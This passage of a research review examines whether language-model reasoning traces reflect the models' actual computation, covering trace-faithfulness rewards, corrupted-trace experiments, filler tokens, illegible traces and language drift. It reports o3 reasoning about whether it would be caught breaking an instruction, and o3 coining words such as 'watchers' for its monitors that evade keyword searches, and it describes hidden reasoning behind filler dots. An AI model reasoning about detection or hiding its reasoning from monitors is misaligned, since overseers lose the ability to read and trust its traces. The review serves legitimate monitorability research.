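To save computation, they estimated CIR from ten evenly spaced cuts instead of one at every token. A weight of 1 worked best in both cases. Training on either measure generally improved the other as well, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also finished at about the usual accuracy, although learning was slower at first.

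A model could easily raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, since the verifier would then have the question both times. The team therefore checked the results with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved.

The examples are more mixed than the scores. One task is to rotate a two-by-two matrix by 810 degrees. After ordinary training, the model wrote that this is the same as rotating it by 90 degrees and described the method without applying it. With the CIR reward, it wrote out the original matrix and the correct result. With the SR reward, it also wrote out the intermediate matrix, which a reader would want.

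But another task asks how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, and there the model trained on CIR produced two long lists of unexplained three-digit numbers and announced that the answer was 557. Asked how many 1s appear in the binary form of 102,202,527, it wrote out a binary number containing eight of them and then reported 16. (The correct count is 17, so the reported number was closer than the working.)

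The definition of CIR helps to explain such traces. Unlike SR, CIR leaves the answer in the trace. If a model invents a number at the end of its reasoning and copies it into the answer, that answer was unlikely at every earlier cut and is very likely after the last one, so CIR is high. Wrong answers could earn this bonus too. A wrong answer with invented working would still earn less than a correct answer whose trace didn't contribute to it, but it would earn more than a wrong answer without such working. On tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy.

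*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a different group despite the shared surname, tested both rewards on another model, Gemma 3 4B. The model was trained on two kinds of ReasoningGym puzzle, with the bonus given only for correct answers. On new puzzles of the same kinds, accuracy was 32.5% with the CIR reward and 34.5% with the ordinary one, which fits the original finding that accuracy holds up. On five kinds of puzzle it hadn't trained on, accuracy was 34.2% with the CIR reward and 41.8% with the ordinary one. Traces averaged 316 tokens with the CIR reward and 1,890 with the ordinary one, and a judge model rated 31% of the steps as informative, compared with 52%.

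The explanation in *CRoS* is that cutting a trace also removes information. A model can therefore score well by writing little until the end, because a trace cut any earlier then contains nothing useful. The SR reward did better on the unfamiliar puzzles, at 43.8%. However, models trained with either reward were less likely than the ordinary model to mention that a planted hint had influenced their answer.

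These results depend on the training set. When the same team trained on only one of the two puzzle types, the CIR reward beat the ordinary reward on unfamiliar puzzles, 43.4% to 39.2%. With five training tasks it was slightly behind, at 39.2% compared with 40.8%. So the CIR reward isn't always harmful, but the plain-language summary by Yu and colleagues, which tells readers that two simple fixes "restore trustworthy reasoning", goes further than the evidence. The fixes raise two measures that a model can also raise without reasoning well. (*CRoS* proposes shuffling the steps instead of cutting them, one of several alternative training objectives.)

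### Whether a low score means the answer was settled

Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near zero to mean that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason. That is probably right in many cases, particularly where the model trained to answer directly did just as well. But a CIR near zero shows only that the probability of the final answer hardly changed over most of the trace.

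The answer's probability might have stayed low throughout the trace. If a model is guessing several entries in a grid, any particular grid is unlikely before the trace, and it remains just as unlikely afterward if the trace has no effect. CIR is then zero even though the model had not settled on an answer. A fair amount of guessing seems likely, since accuracy was around 30% on the eight hardest cases. Reporting the answer's probability after the whole trace alongside CIR would distinguish a model that is confident throughout from one that is unsure throughout.

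The important reasoning might also come early in the trace. A model whose answer depends only on the first tenth of its trace, and which fills the rest with checks, scores about 0.05 in the invented example above. This hardly matters for the one-sentence traces on sudoku and futoshiki, which have no early reasoning to find, but it matters more for long traces. *CRoS* inserted a single sentence revealing the answer at different points in otherwise unchanged traces. Scores on the older test from Lanham and colleagues, which relies on the same kind of cut as CIR, ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where the sentence went.

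A model forced to answer early can also do new computation to reach its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) interprets one of its own results this way, suggesting that a shortened trace left the model enough to work out the same answer again. The full trace may still have contributed to the original answer, even though the model could reach it without the missing part. As Zhai and colleagues point out, cutting a trace tests whether some opening portion is sufficient, not whether a given step is necessary. Finding out when a model commits to an answer requires other tests, such as tracking its internal state as it writes.

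Even if the model did settle on its answer before writing the trace, the trace could still be useful for monitoring. Anwar and colleagues note that a trace can become more faithful without a rise in CIR, by describing more accurately a decision the model has already made. They saw something like this on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. After training intended to make traces more informative, CIR for whether the response was unsafe didn't improve, but the share of responses that followed the plan in the trace rose by 9.3 percentage points. CIR also measures only one yes-or-no property of an answer at a time, which suits puzzles with a single solution but misses many of the ways an essay or a piece of advice can change.

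It's hard to say how the 40 results would carry over to larger models. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, hadn't previously been trained as reasoning models, and could write only 1,024 tokens. A larger model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which should lower CIR. But it also starts out writing better traces, and in these experiments better initial traces allowed useful reasoning to survive. The 7B model showed signs of both effects. SR ended higher on more tasks for it than for the smaller models, so a reader could recover more from its reasoning, but its CIR was still close to zero on some tasks.

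## Mazes and unreadable text: does the content of the reasoning matter?

A model's answer can depend on its trace even if the trace means nothing to a reader. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation whatever the tokens are, and the model might also use its own text in a way that readers can't follow. Some researchers have tested this by training models on traces with the wrong content and measuring how much accuracy fell. Others have tested whether models use traces that look like nonsense. Wrong content did surprisingly little harm to small models trained from scratch on mazes. It did more harm to large pretrained models, and the best-known evidence that such models use gibberish has been partly discredited.

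### Search traces for the wrong maze

Programs can't easily check reasoning in ordinary English, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of open cells and walls, and the model must find a path from a start cell to a goal. Before giving the path, it writes out a search in the style of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes.

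A\* keeps a list of cells to explore. Each cell has a score *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, marks it as closed and adds its open neighbours to the list. The trace records every operation. For example, "create 4 7 c3 c9" adds the cell at (4, 7), which is 3 steps from the start and an estimated 9 from the goal.

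Because each line has an exact meaning, a program can replay the trace and look for illegal operations, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace if the search leads to a different path from the one the model gives. One error makes the whole trace invalid. The path counts as correct if it reaches the goal using only legal moves, even if it isn't the shortest.

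The team trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct A\* trace for each maze, and others from paths alone. For a third group, the team shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze had its own correct path but the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a path.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Loop-free mazes | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
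|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Their traces usually started from the wrong cell or ran through walls, as a search of a different maze would. Yet the models matched or beat those trained on correct traces in nearly every column. Repeating the random-wall runs with a different initialization or a different shuffle changed the results little.

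So the swapped traces can't have helped by describing the search. They might have given the model extra computation before it produced the path, or taught it something general about coordinates and neighbouring cells during training. We can't separate these explanations using the accuracy figures, because they compare models with different training rather than one model with its trace altered.

When the team swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than meaning. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on some correct traces learns to rely on what it writes, and then goes wrong when it writes about a maze other than the one it was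 given.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that correct answers and valid traces are only loosely connected, even in models trained on correct traces. But on familiar loop-free mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths came with a valid trace, which is a close connection given that traces often run to thousands of tokens and a single error invalidates them. The connection was weaker on harder problems. In a separate run, a model trained on searches of up to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500, and about half of its correct paths had invalid traces.

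Trace length was also a poor measure of difficulty on unfamiliar problems. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of the true A\* search was 0.98 on loop-free mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

### What outcome-based training did to the maze traces

The team then trained the models with GRPO. The loop-free model with correct traces became more accurate, and its traces stayed almost always valid. The random-wall model's accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Before GRPO, it solved about 46 of every 100 mazes with a valid trace and 11 with an invalid one. Afterwards, it solved about 39 with a valid trace and 50 with an invalid one, so the whole improvement came from answers whose traces failed the check.

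Traces closed a cell without first adding it to the list much more often than before. The model may have skipped a routine step that a reader could fill in, or it may have stopped following the search, and the validity check does not distinguish between the two.

The swapped loop-free model improved to 99.5% but still produced no valid traces. Its traces could nonetheless have carried information about the maze in a form an A\* checker wouldn't recognize, since training could have favoured such traces once the reward depended on the path.

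### The same test on a pretrained model

In an appendix, the team repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with traces written in structured English.

| Training traces | Loop-free mazes | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
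| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues take this as preliminary support for their main finding, because the model with swapped traces did far better than the same model before fine-tuning, which solved 1.3% of the loop-free mazes. But the more informative comparison is with the model trained on paths alone. Against that model, swapped traces did worse on four of the five maze types tested. Correct traces, meanwhile, raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 points. The benefit of irrelevant traces in the small models therefore didn't appear in this pretrained one, where the content of the trace made a real difference on at least one kind of maze. (The team notes that Qwen3 may have seen similar mazes during its earlier training.)

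### Correct sums with the wrong inputs

Mazes are an unusual task, and the search traces look nothing like ordinary reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on grade-school word problems. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze study. A program generates the problems, so the researchers know exactly which quantities each step should use.

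One problem asks how many organs each salt marsh contains if it has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22, and the 21 + 18 organs in each manatee come to 16. A checker tests whether the trace follows the expected format, defines every name before using it, uses the right quantities and calculates correctly. If the model mistakenly adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, it still gets 16, because there are as many manatees per marsh as glands per manatee. The trace then fails the check, although the final answer is unaffected.

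The team trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces that came with correct answers were malformed or used a name wrongly. A reader could find the faults in the other half only by going back to the problem, and nearly all of those traces used the wrong quantity in some step. No correct answer at the three levels in the table had a trace that failed on arithmetic, so a monitor that checked only the arithmetic would have missed all of these errors. The model had no outcome-based training and no incentive to hide anything, so harder problems alone made its traces less reliable.

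The traces could also mislead a reader about how the model chose its steps. After standard training, the model computed almost nothing it didn't need, which looks like planning. But every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain. When the team asked about an earlier quantity in the same text, the model sometimes kept computing toward the answer to the original question. In problems with more distracting sentences, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

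Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training traces. The table compares the results with a model trained to answer without a trace. A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
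| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Performance was worse with swapped traces than with no trace, the opposite of the result in small maze models. The task may explain the difference. In the word problems, each step depends on the previous result, so extra tokens help little unless they contain those results. But a model may be able to work on several parts of a maze at once.

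Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. The check is all-or-nothing, so a trace that fails it can still contain most of a sound solution. Because the scrambling covered whole sentences, it affected about a fifth of the tokens, but the names and numbers remained in the text for the model to use, and the rest of the trace was intact.

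### Wrong digits and missing steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested similar damage with a much larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,618 mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ and measured its average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
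| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar sentences removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The paper concludes that the structure of the reasoning matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The table supports the claim about structure better than the claim about content. Replacing every step with one from another problem changed both the content and the structure, and left the model worse than it was without fine-tuning. This test is the closest counterpart to the swapped maze traces, although its steps came from many different problems and didn't fit together.

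If 70% of the digits in the training traces are random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% replaced by chance with the same digit), while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. A model that learned those odds and tended to write the most likely digit would still write the correct one. When all the digits are random, the correct digit is no more likely than any other, and accuracy collapses. So the model trained on partly random digits may have learned to ignore the errors, and its answers could have depended on correct arithmetic in its own traces. Corrupting the training examples shows what a model can learn from bad text, but it doesn't show what the model can do without when it solves a problem.

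### Dots in place of words

If meaningless text can help a model, the simplest explanation is that the extra tokens give it more computation. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by replacing reasoning traces with dots, which didn't improve accuracy. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman then found a task on which dots did help (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024).

The task was a version of 3SUM in which the model gets a list of short number strings and must say whether any three add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. With 12 strings, a small transformer was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to chance on this dataset, and 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer.

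The dots work because the network runs all of its layers at every position, whatever token is there. At each dot, one layer can add up a pair of strings and the next can look for a third string that completes the sum. The final position can then check whether any dot found one. A dot can't carry a result back to the first layer, as a written number can, so dots let the network do more calculations in parallel but don't allow longer chains of dependent steps.

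It was difficult to train a model to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues succeeded when half of the training examples showed the pairwise sums written out, so that the model could learn a method that also worked across dots. A model trained only on dots did no better than one that answered immediately. When the written examples used a more natural method, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the skill failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. They judged that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

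*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models can now carry out multi-step reasoning while outputting dots or counting sequences, and recovers intermediate values from the models' hidden states. An auditor with access to the network could therefore see reasoning that is invisible to someone reading the output.

Ordinary sentences could serve the same purpose, and Pfau and colleagues mention repeating the question as one possibility. Many of the ritualistic traces on the 40 puzzle tasks did little more than repeat the question, but they probably didn't provide useful computation, since models trained to answer directly did slightly better.

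### Gibberish before a clear answer

Large models sometimes write reasoning that seems meaningless. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used GPT-4o to grade how hard the reasoning traces of 14 models were to read. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray characters from other scripts, then gave a coherent final response. Claude models' traces were easier to read. Traces tended to be less legible on harder questions and in larger models of the same type.

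Jose then truncated traces at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable text helped the model answer correctly.

But the test can't show that by itself. Truncating a trace also removes any readable reasoning that came later, and stopping a model partway through a hard problem is likely to hurt its performance regardless of what the rest of the trace would have contained. A fairer comparison would cut readable traces equally early on equally hard questions. Deleting only the garbled passages and letting the model continue would be better still.

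The way some of the traces were produced was also a problem. R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it write nonsense. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's R1 experiment with a different provider. The rerun used 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer choices removed, and three responses to each. Higher scores mean less readable text.

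| | Jose's data | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper gives 29.4% for the second row, a difference that nostalgebraist couldn't explain.) R1 became easier to read and more accurate. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing". He accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence.

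Jose and nostalgebraist then clarified what it means for gibberish to help. A model might do better with garbled reasoning than if it stopped early, and better still with readable reasoning. The rerun addresses the comparison between garbled and readable reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that R1's gibberish didn't help even compared with stopping early, but didn't test this. The rerun covered only R1. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models depend less on the provider, but isn't confident.

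The grading is also uncertain. Jose acknowledges that GPT-4o gave some high scores to reasoning that was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports that unreadable traces are difficult to reproduce with open models and that language models have limitations as judges. Legibility also depends on the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) treat it as a matter of what one model can convey to another of different ability, which is closer to the case of a small monitor reading a large model.

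### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 provides better evidence of unusual language, because its developers have examined its traces at different stages of training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, includes samples from before the model's safety training. In one, the model had been told not to use code for a calculation and reasoned about whether anyone would find out if it did, writing "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Another sample contains "Myself want to pass". The grammar is odd and "vantage" seems out of place, but the meaning is easy enough to guess.

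Some words changed their meaning during training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common as reinforcement learning went on. The model increasingly used them to refer to whoever or whatever might be grading or monitoring it from outside the scenario in the prompt. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything related to safety or evaluation. Across five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

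These words have meaning, but they make the reasoning harder to monitor. Someone who searched the traces for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss a passage about "watchers". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the terms only after extensive manual review.

Other words that o3 often uses, including "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", sometimes appear in what researchers call degenerate reasoning, and nobody has identified a clear meaning for them there. The early samples contain some of these words but not the long repetitions that the released o3 became known for, so the repetition may have come partly from later safety training. If so, outcome-based rewards are not the only cause of o3's style.

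### Shorthand, habit or drift

Strange text in a trace could be shorthand that helps the model, or a leftover habit like the vestigial phrases in the loan experiment. The model's language may also have drifted because an outcome-based reward does nothing to correct it.

Some abbreviations in a model's reasoning don't save tokens. In a puzzle about the order of events named after animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", even though each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes only one. This is strange because the model was trained with a length penalty. It looks more like an imitation of how people write notes than a way to save tokens. Shorthand could still help in other ways, for example by grouping several related ideas under one word such as "watchers".

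If the habit is left over from earlier in training, it must have been useful then. Researchers can test this only with copies of the model saved during training. The published o3 analysis tracked what the words meant at each stage, but not whether they improved the answers.

Drift has the most direct support. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found more drift under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning when the base model didn't already have the skill the task required. In one example, a small model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog in its trace. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also ended up using language differently. We would expect this if nothing constrained the language, though two runs could also arrive at different shorthands that worked equally well.

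They also offer a mathematical argument. They define the language drift of a model π as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *P* is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to prompt *x*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero if the model's distribution matches *P*, and large if the model gives very low probability to things that people do write. The first theorem is that RLVR sets no upper limit on this drift, since the reasoning can change in any way at all without lowering the reward. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model must keep giving reasonable probability to its training texts.

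This theorem shows what is possible but not how likely it is, because it covers every sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, including many that no real training run would produce. When developers use GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, that also discourages large changes.

A further, more worrying theorem is that for any limit on drift, a model with a looser limit can earn a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller suggest that developers therefore can't keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without losing performance. But the definition of drift counts changes in the answer as well as in the reasoning, so drift can increase even if the model still writes perfectly clear English. Suppose people get 17 × 24 wrong 5% of the time. If a model gets it wrong once in a thousand attempts, the answers alone add about 0.15 to its drift. At one error in a million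 they add about 0.49, and the figure grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model solves problems most people fail, and its reasoning is still humanlike, it must be writing wrong reasoning before right answers, so its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead write the clear, correct reasoning that a few people would produce. The definition would count that as drift too, even though such reasoning would help a monitor.

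DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. When training R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which grows with the share of words in the target language. The traces became easier to read, but performance fell, though DeepSeek described the loss as slight. Switching languages may have helped the model a little, or the extra reward may have made training for correct answers less effective.

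The language-consistency reward addresses only part of the problem. A monitor that knows both English and Chinese can still follow reasoning that mixes them, and as Sullivan and Koller point out, bilingual people mix languages too. But a trace full of "watchers" and "illusions" would earn the full reward because all its words are English.

### Separating the explanations

Each way of altering a trace can settle a different part of this.

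| Change | If accuracy falls | If accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Train on swapped or scrambled traces | The right content helps this model learn or do the task | The model can learn the task without it, though other models may still use theirs |
| Replace the trace with dots | The model needed the words, or had never learned to use dots | The question and some extra computation were enough |
| Delete the unreadable passages | The model used them, or the gap confused it | The passages were idle, or the model could redo the work |
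| Reword them in plain English | The rewording lost something, or the new style was unfamiliar | The plain version preserved whatever the model was using |

Rewording is probably the most useful test for o3, because it keeps the length and position of the reasoning roughly the same. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording made little difference to an older chat assistant. Someone could replace "watchers" with "graders" throughout o3's traces and let the model continue from each point. If its answers stayed the same, the model would not depend on the unusual word, though it might still depend on the idea behind it. A monitor could then read the traces with a glossary, but someone would have to update the glossary whenever training changed the vocabulary.

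## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Even a trace in plain English can mislead a reader about when the model reached its answer. A model may settle on an answer within a few sentences, then keep writing as if it were still comparing options. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found a lot of this text, especially on easy questions. Their evidence that the text is useless is weaker, and none of them shows that outcome-based training causes models to write it.

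### Finding the point where the answer settles

The simplest way to find when the answer is settled is to force an answer after each step, as Lanham and colleagues did, and see when it stops changing. Another is to train a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations, then apply the probe at every step. This takes less compute, because forcing an answer means running the model again after each step.

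Suppose someone asks a small model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Venus. The table shows an invented ten-step trace.

| Step | Text | Answer if stopped here | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to compare the lengths of their days. | A | 0.22 |
| 2 | A day is the time a planet takes to rotate once. | A | 0.25 |
| 3 | Giant planets tend to spin fast. | B | 0.94 |
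| 4 | Earth takes about 24 hours. | B | 0.95 |
| 5 | Mars takes about 24.6 hours. | B | 0.95 |
| 6 | Venus takes 243 Earth days. | B | 0.96 |
| 7 | Jupiter takes about 10 hours. | B | 0.97 |
| 8 | So the answer looks like B. | B | 0.98 |
| 9 | Wait, let me check Mars again. It is slower than Jupiter. | B | 0.98 |
| 10 | The answer is B. | B | 0.99 |

The answer settles on B at step 3, but the text doesn't give it until step 8. A reader of steps 4 to 7 would think the question was still open. Those steps contain the facts needed to check the answer, but the model would have answered B without them.

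In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced answers after every sentence in reasoning traces from three open-weight models, on mathematics, logic and science problems, to find the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so answers tended to settle suddenly, as in the table. The largest rise came 13–23% of the way through the trace in Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

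*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the point where the model, when forced to answer, first gave the same answer as its final one. This measure can start counting too early, because a model that guesses B, switches to A and later returns to B would count as having reached its answer with the first guess.

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers that came after the answer had settled, 95% of answers stayed the same. When they altered 20% of the numbers before that point and removed the later text, 61% stayed the same. Altering half of the numbers lowered these figures to 72% and 27%. The comparison is uneven because they kept the whole trace only when altering the later numbers. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers,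 so the model was using that text to some extent, even though it could have answered without it.

### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its trace: a probe, a forced answer, and a CoT monitor that saw the question and the text so far. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

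On MMLU-Redux, a probe that used one token at a time predicted R1's answer only 32% of the time, while a probe that used all the tokens so far predicted it 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, so the successful probe was probably reading information already in the network rather than computing the answers itself.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from early in the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The team compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, with a difference in slope of zero meaning that both improved at the same rate. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

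The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. The team told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" if it saw no clear sign of a preference. A less cautious monitor would probably have named the answer sooner.

Model size also affected how early a probe could decode the answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started with near-chance accuracy, while the probe for the full R1 could decode the answer almost immediately. This fits the older finding that models rely less on their reasoning traces when they can do the task without them.

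Scalena and colleagues disagree about the effect of difficulty, having found that the model family had more influence on when answers settled. But they excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace, which are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues would expect the model to commit earliest.

### Five kinds of mismatch

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, from May 2026, classifies mismatches between a model's internal answer and its written one. The team tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, and an R1-distilled counterpart for each of those three. The seven benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH-500), formal logic (PrOntoQA), planning on a graph (ProsQA), logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects, broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and science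 (GPQA-Diamond).

The team read the internal answer with a logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from partway through the network. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the text. A step is aligned if both are true or neither is. In the planet example, steps 3 to 7 are misaligned and the other five are aligned, so alignment is 50%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across all models and benchmarks and ranged from 4.4% to 91.6%.

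The team then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps, with no matching change in the written answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The internal signal and the text strongly disagree | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without any correction in the text | 5.2% |
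| Premature convergence | The internal answer settles at least two steps before the text gives it | 1.4% |

The classes overlap. In the planet example, step 3 is hidden reasoning, steps 4 to 7 are confabulated, and the trace as a whole shows premature convergence.

The team interprets the 58% as text written after the model had settled on its answer, but the definition is looser than that. It requires a steady probability, not a high one. A step can therefore count as confabulated if the text has already given the correct answer and the logit lens still shows a low probability. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces that didn't meet the test for premature convergence. The share of mismatches that really follow an early commitment could therefore be well below 58%. (Gemma 3 27B compresses its output probabilities, which put all 5,880 of its mismatches in this class. Without that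 model, the share is 56.5%.)

The study also found that alignment was lower where traces improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42, but the correlation is 0.09 without the ProsQA benchmark. The ProsQA readings are also hard to interpret. On one problem, the correct answer had a probability above 0.8 from the first step, yet the models tested without a trace almost never solved ProsQA problems.

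### Cutting at a suspect step

To find out whether the suspect steps mattered, the team ran a paired-truncation test on traces in which only one class of mismatch was strong. They cut each trace at a suspect step and made the model answer. They then did the same one or two steps away and at a random step, and compared accuracy. Because each comparison uses cuts from the same trace, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

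| Class | Traces | Accuracy compared with a neighbouring cut | Accuracy compared with a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | 2,088 | +2.8 points | +7.8 points |
| Hidden reasoning | 410 | +4.6 points | +16.1 points |
| Contradictory state | 38 | −5.3 points (not significant) | −5.3 points (not significant) |

The team argues that stopping at a confabulated step shouldn't help if the model needed that step. But they always chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability. A model stopped there should do well, so the choice of step may explain much of the advantage of stopping there. The result is good evidence that the model could already answer at that point, but weaker evidence that it didn't need the confabulated step.

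The benefit over a neighbouring cut was 8.0 points on logical deduction, 7.7 on shuffled objects and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. It was close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between knowledge questions and harder science.

A second test kept the whole trace but replaced one step with text from a different trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2. This is better evidence that confabulated steps matter less than others, although no single step mattered much on average. On PrOntoQA, however, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

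The results for hidden reasoning are ambiguous. Cutting a trace at a jump in probability raised accuracy, although the team had expected such jumps to mark unseen work that the model still needed. They now suspect that many jumps mark the point where the answer becomes fixed. In a follow-up with 73 traces, cutting just before the jump made no clear difference, while cutting just after it raised accuracy by 13.7 points compared with a neighbouring cut.

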